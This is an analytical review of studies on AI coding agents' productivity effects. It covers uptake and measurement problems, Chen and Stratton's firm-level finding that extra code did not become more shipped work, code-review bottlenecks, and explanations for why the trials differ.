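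The formula assumes that the offer affects results only by turning non-users into users, but that seems not to hold for the social-science figures. The two groups' AI use differed by 7 to 11 percentage points. Dividing 14% by those gaps implies that each extra user started 1.3 to 2 times as many additional projects as the average member of the control group started in total. That is hard to believe, and it is more likely that the offer also helped people who would have used AI anyway, because it replaced a chatbot that gives advice with an agent that runs the analysis. The gap in use of coding agents would be a better divisor than the gap in use of AI for a given job. Chance may also have inflated the 14%.

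Comparing users with non-users brings back the selection effect. In the same research, people who had adopted coding agents before the trial produced more than those who had not, and an automated grader rated their work more highly. The adopters might have been more productive without agents too.

Some trials in the table measure the effect of using AI, and others measure the effect of having access to it. Google told its AI group to switch the features on and use them. The 26% from the field experiments applies to developers who used Copilot. METR allowed its developers to use AI but didn't require it, so its results, like the social-science ones, measure the effect of access.

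### Whose failure is low uptake?

A low rate of use doesn't show that the agent is poor or that the users are slow to adapt. A sociologist who gets two free months of access while answering a journal's reviewers may have no data to clean. An economist might reasonably decide that a tool that will soon cost money isn't worth a week of learning. A doctoral student who gives up during installation might have succeeded with an easier installer or an hour of help, so both the software and the lack of training pass the but-for test.

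A trial that offers people a free agent can also find a smaller effect if some of the control group start paying for one themselves, even when neither the agent nor the operator fails. Among the quantitative social scientists whom Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March to 40% in October.

Uptake can also be hard to measure. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, notes that researchers who infer AI use from indirect signals will miss some users and count some non-users. It adds that earlier studies of developers' real-world output mostly covered tools built into code editors, not command-line agents. Even accurate figures wouldn't show what keeps people from using an agent. To find out, a trial could give everyone the agent and offer a random subset help setting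 it up.

### Where does the extra code go?

Even when people write more code with an agent, their employer may not release more software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed work at 718 firms from the first lines of code to the finished feature, using records from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all.

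After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, saved changes by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The number of work items that reached users and projects completed did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews also took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes.

Limited review time can cancel the whole gain from an agent. Suppose a team writes 10 pull requests a week and its reviewers have time for 11. An agent raises the number written to 12.3, but only 11 get through, so output rises by 10% and the queue grows by 1.3 every week. If the agent's code also takes 10% longer to review, the reviewers can handle only 10 a week, which is what the team produced without the agent.

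Another possible explanation is that the work items became larger, so that the same number represented more software. Chen and Stratton checked this by predicting how long each item would take an engineer and found no change in the average. Firms could also have cut staff. The best estimate for engineering jobs is no change, but a fall of up to 13.8% would fit the data. If 13.8% fewer engineers each wrote 30% more code, they would produce only 12% more in total. Job cuts of that size could account for the gap without any bottleneck, though they wouldn't explain why reviews got slower.

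Older assistants had smaller effects at these firms, increasing lines of code by 12%, saved changes by 9% and pull requests by 5%. Only the increase in saved changes was statistically significant. The 5% is an average over everyone at a firm, including people who never opened the tool, so it can be consistent with the 26% from the field experiments. If assistants raised pull requests by 26% for their users and about a fifth of engineers used them, pull requests across the firm would rise by about 5%.

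Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that gains shrink at each stage of production. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but created only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases than developers without AI. They also put more apps in the popular app stores, but downloads and reviews did not rise to match. Downloads and reviews depend on demand, since more apps may compete for the same users, and a better model or operator would not change that.

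The pressure on reviewers is also visible inside an AI company. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that Anthropic's staff produced more code per person as they adopted agents. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. This is one unusual firm's account of itself, but it fits the idea that people's attention has become the scarce resource.

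But changes in review don't always come from agents. Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after they began working with agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened among 228 developers in repositories with no agents. Without that comparison, the changes could easily have been attributed to the agents. Chen and Stratton found a change in the opposite direction, so whether agents create a queue may depend on how strictly a workplace enforces review.

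A pull request stuck in a queue is hard to count as anyone's failure, because more reviewers would get it released, but so might code that needs less correction. The rise in the share of changes sent back suggests that the quality of the code, or of the requests behind it, is part of the problem. If reviewers had only become busier, changes would wait longer, but reviewers would still approve the same share of them.

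### What explains the differences?

The choice of outcome is the explanation with the strongest evidence, because results differ by outcome even within single studies, where the people and tools are the same. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study wrote far more code but finished at most slightly more work. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study were about as fast with AI as without it, but learned less.

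Chance could also explain at least part of the gap between the 56% saving in the web-server trial and the 21% saving at Google, which are about two standard errors apart. Paradis and colleagues think the participants matter most, since Google's engineers are more alike in skill than freelancers. But the task and the tool also differed, so this is a guess. Google's 21% saving and METR's 19% slowdown are about 2.6 standard errors apart, which is harder to explain by chance.

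Familiarity with the code could explain that gap. Google's engineers were new to the files they edited, whereas METR's developers had worked on their projects for years and slowed down most on the kinds of task they knew best. Shen and Tamkin's results don't seem to fit this explanation, since everything about Trio was new to their participants and AI barely helped. Both results would make sense if AI saves the most time for people who know how to do the work but not where things are in the code. Google's engineers knew the language and the company's tools, while Shen and Tamkin's participants had to learn the concepts too. Anthropic similarly suggests that AI may speed up work for which people already have the skills while slowing the learning of new ones. No trial has directly compared these two kinds of unfamiliarity.

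The trials also differed in when they counted work as finished. At Google, the work was done when the tests passed. METR's times include the changes that reviewers asked for, and missing context or poor style may be noticed only during review. A tool that writes passable code quickly would look better under Google's standard.

Newer tools probably help more. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, agents raised pull requests by 23% and assistants by 5%. But the agents arrived later, when the models were better and many people had already practised with assistants. METR's returning developers also had both newer tools and more practice. A trial's date doesn't reliably show which kind of tool it tested, as Shen and Tamkin's 2026 participants had a sidebar assistant rather than an agent.

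The evidence on operators is weakest. Less experienced programmers appeared to gain more in the web-server trial (p = 0.06) and in the field experiments. At Google, the estimate favoured senior engineers but was far from significant. Google engineers who were already frequent AI users did not gain significantly more than the others, though the trial was too small to rule out a useful advantage. None of the trials in the table assigned people to different amounts of training.

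Separating these explanations would take a crossed trial. Engineers could do some tasks in their own project and some in a colleague's, using an assistant, an agent or neither, after either brief or extensive training. It would have to be far larger than METR's first trial, whose 246 tasks were barely enough to distinguish the average effect from zero.
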